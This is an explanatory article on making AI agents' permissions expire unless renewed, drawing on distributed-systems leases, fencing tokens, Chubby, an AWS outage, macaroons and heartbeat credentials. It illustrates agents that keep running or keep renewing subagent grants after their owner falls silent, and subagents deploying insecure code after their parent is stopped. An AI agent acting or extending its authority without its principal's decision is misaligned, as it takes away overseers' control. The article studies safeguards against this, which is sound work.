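# AI agent authority that lapses unless it is renewed

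## What it means for an agent's authority to lapse

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as reading files, running other software, moving data and spending money. It needs permission from a person or an organisation to do these things. Some permissions last until the giver withdraws them, while others lapse on a set date unless the giver renews them. Leases of land and statutes with expiry clauses already lapse this way, and computer scientists have proposed the same arrangement for agents.

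Suppose a company wants to move its order-handling software from its own servers to a cloud provider. The engineer who owns the project gives an agent eleven days to do it. The agent is allowed to read the old database, create servers at the cloud provider, write to them, spend up to a fixed budget and, near the end, switch customers over to the new system and delete the old one. It divides the work among subagents, which it starts and directs. The engineer reads its reports and answers its questions for two days, then stops replying on day three. The engineer may be ill or on a long flight, or may have lost their job and email account that morning. The agent can't tell which, because in each case its messages get no reply.

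### The same silence under two kinds of permission

Suppose the permission lasts until someone revokes it. The agent then keeps copying records on day four as it did on day two, and when a question gets no answer, it picks the likelier option and continues. It switches the customers over on day nine and deletes the old database on day eleven. The owner may have learned on day three that a lawsuit obliges the company to keep those records, and fallen ill before telling anyone, but nothing in the arrangement stops the deletion. The permission also continues past day eleven, which was only the deadline for the work, so the agent can still create servers and spend money on day forty. A colleague could revoke the permission, but only if they know it exists, have the authority to end it and think to do so. Open-ended permissions like this are common partly because they are easy to set up. NIST's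 *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, observes that long-lived keys are often the quickest way to get an agent working.

Now suppose that the permission lasts two days at a time. The owner grants it on the morning of day one and renews it at the end of day two, which extends it to the end of day four, but does not renew it again. On day five, the old database rejects the agent's reads and the cloud provider rejects its writes, without anyone having to notice a problem or order the agent to stop. The old records survive, but the migration is left half finished, and if the owner was only on a flight, the company has lost working days unnecessarily.

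The company in this story is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the owner speaks for it. Security researchers often use the word more loosely. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) counts agents and services among the principals, and *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) allows that the acting principal may be an agent that another agent started. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of renewal because it identifies the party whose silence lets the agent's authority lapse.

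A *grant* is a specific permission from the principal, with a scope (what the agent may do, and to what) and an end. Permission to read the old database and permission to delete it are separate grants, and the owner can give them for different lengths of time. The *term* is how long a grant is valid before somebody must renew it. It can be very short, as in "expires in 10 seconds", one of Ibrahim and Li's sample conditions. *Renewal* moves the end of a grant to a later time without changing its scope. It differs from what Zhou and Zhang call an approval, an explicit yes to a sensitive operation or to a wider grant. Letting the agent go on copying for two more days is a renewal, while adding the payroll system to the job is an approval.

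A grant *lapses* when its term runs out without being renewed. *Revocation* is an explicit act that ends a grant early or ends one that has no term. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes revocation as how a principal ends an agency relationship at common law, and repeats a warning that stopping an agent may also mean intervening with each of its subagents.

An owner who is present and paying attention can get much the same result from a grant of authority that lasts until revoked as from one that lapses unless renewed. The two differ when the owner says nothing, because the first continues and the second ends. An open-ended grant can therefore let work go on when the owner wanted to stop it but could not say so, while a lapsing grant can stop work that the owner was content to continue but could not renew in time. Which is worse depends on what the agent was about to do. An unwanted deletion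 is permanent, while a pause in copying mostly causes delay, though a pause halfway through the switch of customers could do a good deal more harm.

There is some evidence that old permissions cause trouble in practice. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reconstructed the permission rules of eight production agents and showed, on three agent systems, that authority an agent had acquired legitimately could still be exploited after the circumstances behind the user's consent had changed. Matching permissions more closely to actions reduced the exposure but didn't remove it, because time still passes between the consent and the act. A term limits that time, but it doesn't protect against a change of circumstances within the term, such as on the first morning of a two-day term.

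Authority that lapses can also be revoked early. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes that an agent hold a small set of baseline permissions and get anything further only as a lease, a right valid for a fixed term. In its example figures, read permission lasts up to 60 minutes and write permission up to 20. The extra authority ends when the lease expires, when the agent returns it early, or when a budget for holding such authority runs out, and the issuer can still revoke it before then. NIST seems to want both lapse and revocation too. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the agency's October 2026 tenets keep an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable. The disagreement is therefore about whether authority should end or continue by default, since either default allows revocation.

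Something outside the agent also has to enforce the lapse. If the owner had just written "stop after two days unless you hear from me" in the agent's instructions, the grant would end only if the agent complied. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the issuer of the permission withdraws it whether or not the agent cooperates.

A lapse stops an action only if some system checks the grant when the action is due to happen. Suppose an agent's grant ends on the night of day four. Earlier that day, the agent asks the cloud provider to delete a temporary copy of the customer records on day seven, and the provider accepts. The deletion will go ahead unless the provider checks the grant again on day seven. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same gap for revocation. In its example, a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation,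 revokes the agent's token (the digital credential that carries its permission) and sees the local process exit, but a message already in a queue can still trigger the cancelled action. The paper treats the expiry of a credential the same way, as proof only that one path to the action has closed.

### Dead-man's switches and heartbeats

The dead-man's switch is the simplest machine with this default. On many trains, the driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed for the train to keep running. If the driver faints and lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. Many lawnmowers have a bar that works the same way. The switch has the same effect whatever the reason for letting go. However, a slumped body or a heavy object can hold a pedal down even when the driver isn't alert. Many railways have therefore added vigilance devices, which require the driver to respond to periodic prompts.

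A *heartbeat* is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If none arrives within a set time, the receiver treats the sender as gone, whether the sender has crashed or the connection has failed. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a preprint from the security company SentinelOne, describes a system in which agents' permissions depend on this signal. A parent agent issues a signed heartbeat every ten seconds, and each of its subagents must attach a recent one to every request it makes to a service. The service checks the heartbeat's age against its own clock. Deochake calculates that the subagents lose access at most forty seconds after the parent stops, even if no stop message reaches them. This guarantee holds only if the clocks roughly agree and nobody has stolen the parent's signing key.

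Some agent products use "heartbeat" in a different sense, for a timer that sets an agent working when no person has written to it. OpenClaw is a program for running AI agents, and its documentation has used the word for a timer that wakes the agent, every thirty minutes by default, to look for anything that needs attention. (Another version of the documentation calls this job a "proactive check" and refers to "former" heartbeat monitors, so OpenClaw may be dropping the name.) Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a command that repeats an instruction whenever a session is idle and a chosen interval has passed. A timer firing is not evidence that anybody still wants the work. The Nous Research product even adds the repeated instruction to the conversation as an ordinary user message, so a system that relied on recent user messages to tell whether a user was present would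 wrongly conclude that one was.

### Renewal by a machine and renewal by a person

Deochake's heartbeats come from an agent, so they are a form of *automatic renewal*, in which a machine extends the grant. Such renewal shows that a process is running, but not that anyone has made a decision. *Deliberate renewal* is an act of the principal, meant to show a fresh decision.

The migration shows how an agent's permission can be recently renewed without any recent human involvement. Suppose the controlling agent holds an open-ended grant from the owner and gives each subagent a ten-minute grant, which it renews for as long as the subagent has work to do. After the owner falls silent on day three, the controlling agent goes on renewing these grants six times an hour. Between the start of day four and the end of day eleven, it can renew each subagent's grant 1,152 times. An auditor who looked only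 at the subagents would never find a permission more than ten minutes old, even though no human had been involved for over a week.

Automatic renewal still helps with the opposite failure, in which the controlling program stops but its subagents do not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separately lists the risk that subagents keep running with nobody governing them after someone terminates their supervising agent. Deochake's motivating case is an operator who shuts down a coding agent that has begun to write insecure patches, while its fifty subagents, each with a token good for an hour, go on submitting and deploying the code. Heartbeats would cut the subagents off well under a minute after the parent stopped. But Deochake says the protocol does not detect misbehaviour and relies on outside monitoring, human or automatic, to shut the parent down. The heartbeats therefore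 continue if the parent keeps running after the human has gone.

Whether the subagents lose their authority when the owner stops responding depends on the grant at the top of the chain. If the controlling agent's grant lasts two days, only the owner can renew it, and no subagent's grant can outlast it, then the controlling agent loses its authority at the end of day four and can no longer renew anything. All the subagents' grants will have expired by then too. The owner could easily defeat this arrangement by getting tired of reminders on day two and writing a short script that renews the grant every other night. The records would still show renewals in the owner's name, and the migration would again run to day eleven without anyone deciding that it should continue.

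### Three positions

Lapsing authority matters mainly when agents work for a long time or without supervision. Zhu and Wang wrote in September 2026 that long-running agents "routinely outlive the interaction that launched them". A single task can leave behind scheduled jobs, queued messages, reservations and credentials held by other agents, all of which can still have effects after the original program has closed.

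People who accept that description still disagree about how an agent's authority should end. Some think it should lapse unless the principal renews it, so that an agent whose principal has disappeared stops without anyone having to act. Others think it should last until the principal revokes it, so that a missed message does not halt work the principal still wants. Still others would end it when the migration is finished, whether on day eight or day fourteen, because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, a token with a date on it can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it.

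## How leases work and what they guarantee when machines fail

Computer scientists were making rights expire long before anyone built AI agents, because computers on a network have the same problem with one another that the agent had with its owner. When one machine stops answering, the others can't tell whether it has crashed, is running slowly or has lost its connection. Engineers call it *partial failure* when some machines stop while the rest carry on. A machine can stop waiting for a reply after a set time, but Kleppmann (2016) points out in *How to do distributed locking* that such a timeout is only a guess that something is wrong, and the silent machine may still be working.

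An ordinary lock gives one program exclusive use of a file or other resource until that program releases it. If the program crashes before releasing it, every other program that needs the resource waits indefinitely. The others can't safely break the lock, because the holder may only be slow and about to write. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez (2016), calls a lock with no automatic release "basically useless" for this reason.

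A right that lasts until it is revoked causes trouble when the revocation can't get through. Suppose a file server lets workstations keep copies of a file until it tells them that the file has changed, and it can't reach one of them. The server can wait for that workstation to acknowledge the change, but the wait may never end, as Yin, Alvisi and colleagues note in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*. Or it can make the change anyway. The Andrew file system did that, according to Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989), and a workstation that had lost contact could go on using an outdated copy for up to ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server should wait, but only for a time fixed in advance.

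### Gray and Cheriton's protocol

They designed leases for V, a distributed system whose workstations fetched files from a shared server. Each workstation kept copies of files it had read (its *cache*) to save fetching them again, and those copies had to stay correct when somebody else changed the originals. A lease in this system is a promise from the server that nobody will change a file for a fixed term unless the leaseholder agrees. It works like this:

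1. A workstation asks for a file. The server sends it, along with a lease of, say, ten seconds.
2. During those ten seconds, the workstation reads its own copy without contacting the server.
3. After that, the workstation must extend the lease before using the copy again. If the file has changed, the server sends the new version.
4. When another workstation wants to change the file, the server holds the change back and asks every leaseholder for approval. A workstation that approves discards its copy.
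5. If a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change.

While a change is waiting, the server grants no new leases on the file, so a stream of readers can't delay the change forever.

An ordinary lock has no equivalent of the fifth step. The server can proceed without determining whether the silent workstation has crashed or only lost its connection, because a workstation that is still running stops using the copy when its own clock shows that the lease has expired.

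The server can also crash and lose its record of who holds which leases, while the workstations go on relying on them. Gray and Cheriton have it save only the longest term it has granted. After restarting, it delays all changes for that long, by which time every old lease will have expired. Keeping a full record on disk would avoid some of the delay, but Gray and Cheriton thought the extra disk traffic rarely worthwhile when terms are short. Yin and colleagues describe a variant in which the server saves the latest expiry time of any lease, so a server that restarts after that time needn't wait.

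Honouring old leases is the cautious choice here because the danger is changing a file that somebody is still reading. For an agent with permission to delete a database, the cautious choice is to stop honouring them. A permission service that has lost its records could refuse every request until the principal renews the agent's permission. But if some resource might still accept the first agent's credentials, the service would have to wait for old grants to expire before giving the job to a second agent.

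The server can also end a lease on purpose by not extending it. Commands and program libraries accounted for almost half of all reads in the V measurements and none of the writes, so Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server regularly broadcast an extension for all of these files to every workstation. To replace one of the files, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing lease to expire. It doesn't have to contact any workstation, or even know which ones hold the lease. Workstations may also ask for extensions before they need them, which speeds up reading, but an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is using, so a current lease no longer shows that anybody wants the file.

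### What a longer term saves

A short term keeps the wait short when a machine fails, but it requires more renewal messages. Gray and Cheriton's model of this trade-off starts from the fact that the holder can safely use a lease for slightly less time than the server grants:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term at the server and t_c is the usable term at the holder. The message that carries the lease takes m_prop to travel and m_proc to process at each end, so m_proc is counted twice. ε allows for *clock skew*, the difference between two machines' clocks at the same moment.

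Suppose the server grants a lease of ten seconds, the message takes 50 milliseconds to travel and 1 millisecond to process at each end, and ε is 100 milliseconds. The holder can then use the lease for 9.848 seconds. If the server granted only a tenth of a second, the delays and ε would add up to more than the term, and the holder could not use the lease at all. Such a lease is worse than none, because the server still has to get the holder's approval for every change, while the holder can never read its copy without asking.

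The server's load, in messages per second spent on keeping the copies correct, is:

2NR/(1 + R·t_c) + NSW

Each of N workstations reads the file R times a second and writes to it W times a second, and S of them have a copy when one writes. The first part of the formula counts messages for renewals. Each renewal takes two messages, a request and a reply, and covers the read that prompted it plus the R·t_c reads that follow during the term. The second part counts messages for approvals. Each write takes one broadcast request and S − 1 replies, or S messages in all. When only the writer has a copy (S = 1), the second part drops out because the request to write already implies the writer's approval.

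In the V measurements, R was 0.864 reads a second. For an unshared file, the formula gives these loads:

| Usable term | Messages per second, per workstation | Share of the load at a zero term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.728 | 100% |
| 1 second | 0.927 | 54% |
| 5 seconds | 0.325 | 19% |
| 10 seconds | 0.179 | 10% |
| 30 seconds | 0.064 | 4% |
| 60 seconds | 0.033 | 2% |

With a lease term of zero, keeping copies correct made up 30% of the server's traffic. A ten-second lease removed about 90% of that traffic, and extending the lease to sixty seconds removed less than nine percentage points more. The ten-second lease therefore cut total traffic by 27%, to within 4.5% of the level with leases that never expire. Gray and Cheriton calculated that on a slower network, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, responses would be 10.1% slower with ten-second leases than with endless ones, and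 3.6% slower with thirty-second leases.

Leases on shared files can generate more messages than they save. The formula gives a lower load than the zero-term load of 2NR only if α = 2R/(SW) is greater than 1 and t_c is greater than 1/(R(α − 1)). If many workstations share a file and often change it, α may be 1 or less. No term is then long enough to reduce the load, and Gray and Cheriton would give the file a term of zero.

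These numbers rest on thin evidence from one workstation recompiling the V file server, so the results for shared files are calculated rather than measured. For unshared files, a simulation using the recorded reads and writes came close to the model's curve. The case for short terms was even stronger in the simulation, because real reads come in bursts.

Short leases also save no messages when reads are far apart. Yin and colleagues observe that on the web, minutes can pass before somebody reads the same object again, and by then a lease of a few seconds has expired. They gave each client a long lease on each object and a short lease on the whole group, and let it use an object only while both were valid. One short renewal could then serve many objects. In simulations that limited the server's wait to 100 seconds, this method needed 40% fewer messages than ordinary leases. The owner in the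 migration could do something similar, with separate long grants for the database, the cloud servers and the budget, and one short grant on which all of them depend, so that there is one grant to renew instead of three. But the model covers only messages between machines, and a renewal that needs a person's attention is a much greater burden than a message.

### What a lease guarantees

A lease guarantees that the holder's right ends by a known time, even if no messages get through. According to Gray and Cheriton, leases keep copies correct through lost messages, broken connections and crashes on either side, as long as the server doesn't lose completed writes when it crashes.

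The guarantee also requires the server's and holder's clocks to run at nearly the same rate, with a known limit on the difference. They needn't show the same time of day, because the server can state the term as a duration. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may let somebody change the file while the holder is still using the old copy. The opposite errors only make the holder stop using its copy early, which adds some traffic. The guarantee doesn't hold if a machine breaks the protocol or someone deliberately tampers with a clock.

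Finally, something has to check the lease when the holder uses it. In V, the workstation checks its own lease before it reads its own copy. That works for cooperative software reading a local file, but it is much less safe when the holder is changing something on another machine, even if the holder is cooperative.

### A holder that wakes up late

Kleppmann gives the standard example. A program takes a lease on a file in shared storage, reads the file and prepares a change. The system running the program then pauses it to reclaim unused memory. These pauses are usually brief but have sometimes lasted minutes. Meanwhile the lease expires, and a second program takes a new lease and writes its own change. When the first program resumes, it goes straight on to write to the file and overwrites the second program's change. Kleppmann reports that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

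Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Eliminating pauses wouldn't be enough either, because the network can delay a write after the program sends it. In one incident at GitHub, the code-hosting service, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

Kleppmann's solution is a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time the lock service grants a lease. The holder attaches its number to every request. In his example, the first program has token 33 and the second has token 34. The storage server processes the write marked 34 and records the number, so it rejects the write marked 33 when that arrives later. The lock service can't do this alone, because the storage server has to compare the numbers.

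In the migration, suppose the first agent's grant lapses at the end of day four and the company gives the job to a second agent, with the higher fencing token. If a delayed write from the first agent reaches the new system on day six, after the second agent has started work there, the system refuses it because it has already recorded the higher token. But if nobody takes over after the owner falls silent, 33 remains the highest token on record, and the late write goes through. To stop it, the system must also check whether the grant has expired, either by its own clock or by asking the issuer.

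A smaller gap remains just after a handover, until the new holder's first request reaches the resource. Kleppmann narrows it by asking for tokens on every access, including reads.

### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann's post criticizes Redlock, a method for granting locks with Redis, a fast data store. antirez had proposed Redlock so that programs could still take and release locks when some Redis servers were down. A program asks five servers for the lock and, if a majority grant it, holds it for a limited time. Kleppmann thought Redlock was excessive for a lock that only prevents duplicate work, since one server would be enough, and unsafe for a lock that has to prevent lost or corrupted data.

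Martin Kleppmann had two objections to Redlock. First, it gives each lock holder a random value, and a storage server can't tell from two such values which holder came later. Second, its safety depends on timing. Suppose there are five servers, a program gets the lock from A, B and C, and C's clock then jumps forward. C drops the lock early, and a second program gets it from C, D and E. Both programs have now been granted the lock by a majority of the servers.

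antirez replied a day later. He conceded that Redis should use the operating system's monotonic clock, which changes to the time of day don't affect, and promised to make the change. With clocks of that kind, he argued, the servers only need to measure intervals to within a margin such as 10%, which ordinary computers can do. Kleppmann had also described a program that pauses while the servers' replies are on their way to it. antirez pointed out that a Redlock client reads the time before and after it acquires the lock, and treats the lock as invalid if too much time has passed. That does seem to answer the example. It doesn't help when the pause comes after the second reading, and antirez said so, adding that every lock with an expiry has this problem.

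Their disagreement about fencing tokens matters more for agents. antirez asked why anyone who can make a resource reject late requests would need a strong lock. He thought people need such locks mostly for resources they don't control, such as another company's service or equipment that moves physical objects, and those resources won't compare tokens. If the resource can support such a check, he would store the holder's random value in it at the start of the job and allow the final write only if that value is still there. Kleppmann replied that antirez had made some good points, but he stood by his own conclusions.

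Both methods leave the last check to the resource. Without that check, an expiring lock can't stop a late action, and the two men disagree about this less than they seem to. The cloud provider in the migration can check the agent's credentials on every request, but a supplier's online order form has no record of the agent's grant and will accept a late order. The company could route the agent's orders through its own checkpoint, but an order could still be delayed after passing it.

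### Chubby's grace period and lock-delay

Google had working answers to several of these problems ten years earlier in Chubby, a lock service designed largely to help its other systems choose which of several servers is in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a kind of fencing token called a *sequencer*, which names the lock and includes a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. A server that receives a sequencer can compare it with the latest one it has seen, or use Chubby's records to check whether it is still valid. The second method can also catch a former holder when no one else has taken the lock since.

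Chubby uses a *lock-delay* to protect servers that can't check sequencers. When a holder crashes or loses contact, Chubby stops anyone else from taking the lock for a set period of up to one minute. This gives the old holder's last requests time to arrive before a new holder starts work. Burrows calls the method imperfect, and the 90-second delay at GitHub would have outlasted even the longest lock-delay.

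A program keeps its Chubby locks as long as its *session* is valid, and the session depends on a lease that each renewal extends by 12 seconds by default. The program sends a renewal request to Chubby's master server, which waits until the lease has nearly run out before extending it and replying. The program then immediately sends another request. Renewals made up 93% of all requests in the sample Burrows reports, and an overloaded master may lengthen the lease to about 60 seconds to receive fewer of them.

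If the reply doesn't come, the lease eventually runs out by the program's own clock, but the program can't determine whether the master has ended the session. Chubby's software on the program's side then blocks further calls to Chubby, warns the program that its session is in "jeopardy", and waits through a *grace period* of 45 seconds by default. The program keeps its claim to the locks during this time, and the warning gives it a chance to stop its other work too. If a renewal succeeds before the grace period ends, the program carries on with its locks intact; otherwise the session is over.

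Chubby treats a failure of the master differently from a failure of the program, and lets authority continue when the renewal system itself breaks down. The master is one of a group of servers, typically five, and if it fails, the others elect a replacement, usually within seconds. Leases run on the master's clock, so none expires while there is no master. The new master then extends every session to the longest term the old one might have granted. This approach suits a service whose outages are mostly short. Burrows counted 61 outages over a combined 700 days of operation at several installations, and 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds.

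Some programs were designed in ways that lost this benefit. Many developers programmed their software to crash whenever it received notice of a new master. One team's system, spread across a hundred or more machines, started recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes each time the master changed.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a much longer failure on the night of 19 October 2025, involving both a check that had gone out of date and a mass expiry of leases. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program writes plans for which addresses to publish, and three copies of a second program apply them. Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

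That night, one of the copies was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region, another copy had already applied a much newer plan there, and the slow copy replaced it with the old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up. This removed every address for the service at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and other systems could no longer connect to it. The slow copy's check was correct when made but out of date by the time the copy wrote its plan, like a lease check before a long pause. If the system had compared the plans again at each write, as a storage server compares fencing tokens, it should have rejected the old one.

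An AWS management program keeps a lease on each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines. It renews the lease by checking on the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed when DynamoDB did, and the leases gradually timed out over the next two and a half hours. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. But AWS starts new ones only on servers with a current lease, so customers who tried to start a virtual machine got errors, some of which reported insufficient capacity.

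AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 AM, and the management program began re-establishing leases across the whole fleet. The fleet was so large that attempts timed out before they finished, and further attempts joined the queue. The program stopped making progress, a state that AWS calls congestive collapse, and the engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines running the program, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again, three hours after the engineers had fixed the original fault. A backlog of network updates then caused more problems, and new virtual machines didn't launch normally until 1:50 PM.

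Expiry did more damage in Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large sets of data. The computers in a Redshift cluster hold credentials that need regular refreshing. If the credentials expire, Redshift automatically replaces the underlying virtual machines. AWS couldn't supply new ones that night, so some clusters got stuck partway through the replacement and couldn't answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

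A company that runs many agents could have the same kind of outage if they all renew through one permission service. If that service failed, agents would lose their authority even if their principals were present and wanted the work to continue, and their renewal requests would all arrive at once when it recovered. The company could stagger expiry times to spread the load and practise the recovery beforehand, as AWS now plans to do with its management program. It could also stop the clock on every grant while the service is down, as Chubby does. That would prevent a mass lapse, but an agent whose principal had disappeared would keep its authority until the service came back.

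## The case for authority that lapses unless renewed

People who want an agent's authority to lapse by default worry about stop orders that never take effect. A network outage may block the order, or the order may stop the main agent but miss its subagents. In the migration, nobody sends one. If the agent's authority lapses unless someone renews it, the agent loses its access in all of these cases.

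Cyber Daily's opinion piece *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions* focuses more on neglect than on emergencies. Once an automated process has worked for several weeks, people stop noticing it. Meanwhile its purpose shifts, it gains connections to other systems, and the staff who set it up move on. The original permissions no longer suit the job, and the risk grows without anyone deciding to accept it. The piece proposes an "authority lease", which lets an agent do a defined job for a defined period and expires unless a named person renews it. The lease names that person and states the agent's purpose in plain language. It also lists what the agent may use and do, when the lease ends, and what evidence renewal requires, such as how often staff had to step in.

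An authority lease ends a permission if nobody reviews it, whereas a permission subject to ordinary access reviews continues until someone reviews it and finds that nobody can justify it.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, also want permissions to be renewable and revocable. They point out that an instruction such as "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and leaves unclear whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. They would therefore put the limits in a separate object that software can enforce. It would list the resource, the permitted operation, any limits on amounts, the expiry date, the required approvals and whether the agent may pass the permission on. Zhu and Cai propose this as a research agenda and have not tested it.

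Expiry also limits what an attacker can do. Tallam (2026) notes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that someone who takes over an agent can use only the permissions that have not yet expired. If a thief copied the migration agent's credential at noon on day three, the copy would stop working at the end of day four, whereas a copy of an open-ended credential would work until somebody noticed the theft and revoked it. Expiry helps much less against a fast attack, since the thief could delete the old database with one request.

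### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

An expiry date is of little use if the agent can change it or give a subagent a later one. *Capability tokens*, unforgeable digital objects that let their holders take specified actions, can prevent both. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed one well-known kind, the macaroon, for web services (*Macaroons*, 2014).

Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it, as with the cookies that websites store in a browser. But a macaroon also carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and the service checks all of them on every request. A caveat can limit which files the holder may access, what it may do to them, or which network address it must use, or it can set a time after which the holder can no longer make requests.

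The caveats depend on a function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. In one of Birgisson and colleagues' examples, a storage service with a secret key K issues a macaroon for numbered chunks of data. The codes form a chain, in which each one becomes the key for the next:

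s₀ = HMAC(K, a random identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only chunks 100 to 500")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the two caveats and the last code, s₂. Its holder can add a third caveat without contacting the service by computing HMAC(s₂, new caveat) and replacing s₂ with the result. But the holder can't remove "read only" without s₁, which nobody can recover from s₂. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from K and the listed caveats, then compares the final code with the one in the macaroon. If anyone has deleted or changed a caveat, the codes won't match.

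Time limits work the same way. In another example, an online forum holds a macaroon that is valid until 3 PM on 8 May 2013. From it, the forum derives a macaroon for a user with an added limit of 1 AM on 1 May. Both limits must hold, so the user's macaroon expires at the earlier time. If the user added a caveat with a date in June, that would not extend it. Madden (2024), in slides for a talk on macaroons, gives the same rule for combining them with OAuth, a widely used standard for access tokens. The token expires on the earliest of the original date and any dates that holders have added.

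Suppose the owner in the migration gives the controlling agent a macaroon that expires at the end of day four. The controlling agent derives one from it for a subagent, limited to reading a single table until noon on day three. If the controlling agent tried to give the subagent until day eleven, the subagent's macaroon would still contain the day-four limit and would fail on day five. Even if the controlling agent handed over its own macaroon with no added limits, the subagent's authority would end at the end of day four.

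Before its own macaroon expires on day four, the controlling agent can derive new short-lived macaroons as often as it likes. No holder can renew its own macaroon, so to continue past day four the agent needs a new one from the service or from someone who holds one with a later limit.

Birgisson and colleagues also allow a caveat that requires a fresh proof from another service. The owner could use this to renew many macaroons at once. The subagents would fetch a proof from a separate approval service that the owner still approved of the migration, and each macaroon would be valid only with a recent proof. Deochake points out that such a proof remains valid until it expires, even if its issuer is no longer trustworthy. The proof therefore also needs a short term.

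Macaroons have practical drawbacks. Anyone who copies one can use it within its caveats, and only the service that holds K can check it. Madden adds that they have no formal standard and that few people like the software library used in place of one.

### Renewal as a new delegation

Tallam extends the idea from tokens to the whole chain of people and agents through which authority has passed. Each link in the chain records who received authority, which permissions, when, and for how long, and the delegator signs it. When an agent asks to do something, the system first removes every expired permission from every link. It then allows only what remains in all of them:

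K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is what the original principal still holds, Kₙ is what the acting agent holds, and K* is what the agent may do.

Tallam requires that no agent give a subagent a longer term than its own. Under that rule alone, a subagent's authority could still outlast the controlling agent's. For example, a controlling agent in the last hour of a two-day grant could give a subagent a two-day term, which would end almost two days after the controlling agent's. The formula prevents this because it requires a permission to be in every link, and an expired permission is no longer in the controlling agent's link.

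The design forbids open-ended delegation. For long jobs, a controller delegates the same authority again at intervals, and the system records each renewal. This would help the auditor who, earlier in the migration, saw only subagents with permissions less than ten minutes old. The records contain the full chain of delegation, so the auditor could see that the owner had signed nothing since day two. However, the controller may be a program, and Tallam doesn't require a person to be involved at any particular interval.

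Tallam built the part of the system that makes these decisions. In tests it never let a subagent exceed its delegator's authority, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. That suggests the checks are fast enough to run on every action, but Tallam has not tested the full design on working agents.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system with two levels of authority for agents that repeat a job on a schedule. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which identifies the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The standing delegation allows AgentBound to issue a short-lived *task delegation* at the start of each run, with a narrower scope and its own expiry. The agent can't use the standing delegation itself to act.

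Before issuing each task delegation, AgentBound fetches the owner's current rules for the agent and writes a hash of them (a short digital fingerprint) into the new credential. If the owner forbids purchases above $500, the rule applies from the next run, and the owner doesn't have to authorize the agent again. A thief who copies a task delegation can use it only briefly. The owner can also end the whole arrangement by revoking the standing delegation.

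If the owner stops responding, though, AgentBound keeps issuing task delegations until the standing delegation expires. With a standing delegation of a year, an agent that runs every night could receive hundreds of new credentials after its owner had left the company. The short lifetime of these credentials protects against theft but not against the owner's absence, which only the standing delegation's expiry date addresses. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

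### Heartbeat-bound credentials

A subagent that can't reach the issuer of its short-lived credentials can't get new ones. Deochake's heartbeat system reduces this dependence on the issuer. One heartbeat serves all of a parent's subagents, and services can check it without contacting a central authority.

Each agent has a private key for signing and a public key that others use to check its signatures. From its private key, a parent derives a second pair of keys used only for heartbeats. It also derives a secret from which it makes its subagents' private keys:

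subagent's private key = HDDerive(parent's derivation secret, subagent's name)

binding = H(parent's public heartbeat key ‖ subagent's name)

HDDerive is a method cryptocurrency wallets use to make many keys from one. A subagent can't use its own key to work out its parent's. H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The binding goes into the subagent's credential and ties it to one parent's heartbeats, so the subagent can't use another agent's heartbeats to keep running.

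Three algorithms then do the work:

1. *The parent makes a heartbeat.* It divides time into numbered periods, or epochs, of length Δh. In each epoch it hashes its public heartbeat key together with the epoch number, and signs the result.
2. *The subagent proves its authority.* The service sends it a random number. The subagent joins that number to the epoch number and the parent's heartbeat signature, and signs all three with its own key.
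3. *The service checks the proof.* It rejects the request if the heartbeat is more than W_max/Δh epochs old by its own clock. It then checks the parent's signature, the binding and the subagent's signature, and rejects the request if any of them is wrong.

W_max is the greatest age that the service accepts, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. After the parent stops, its subagents lose access within

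W_max + Δh + ε

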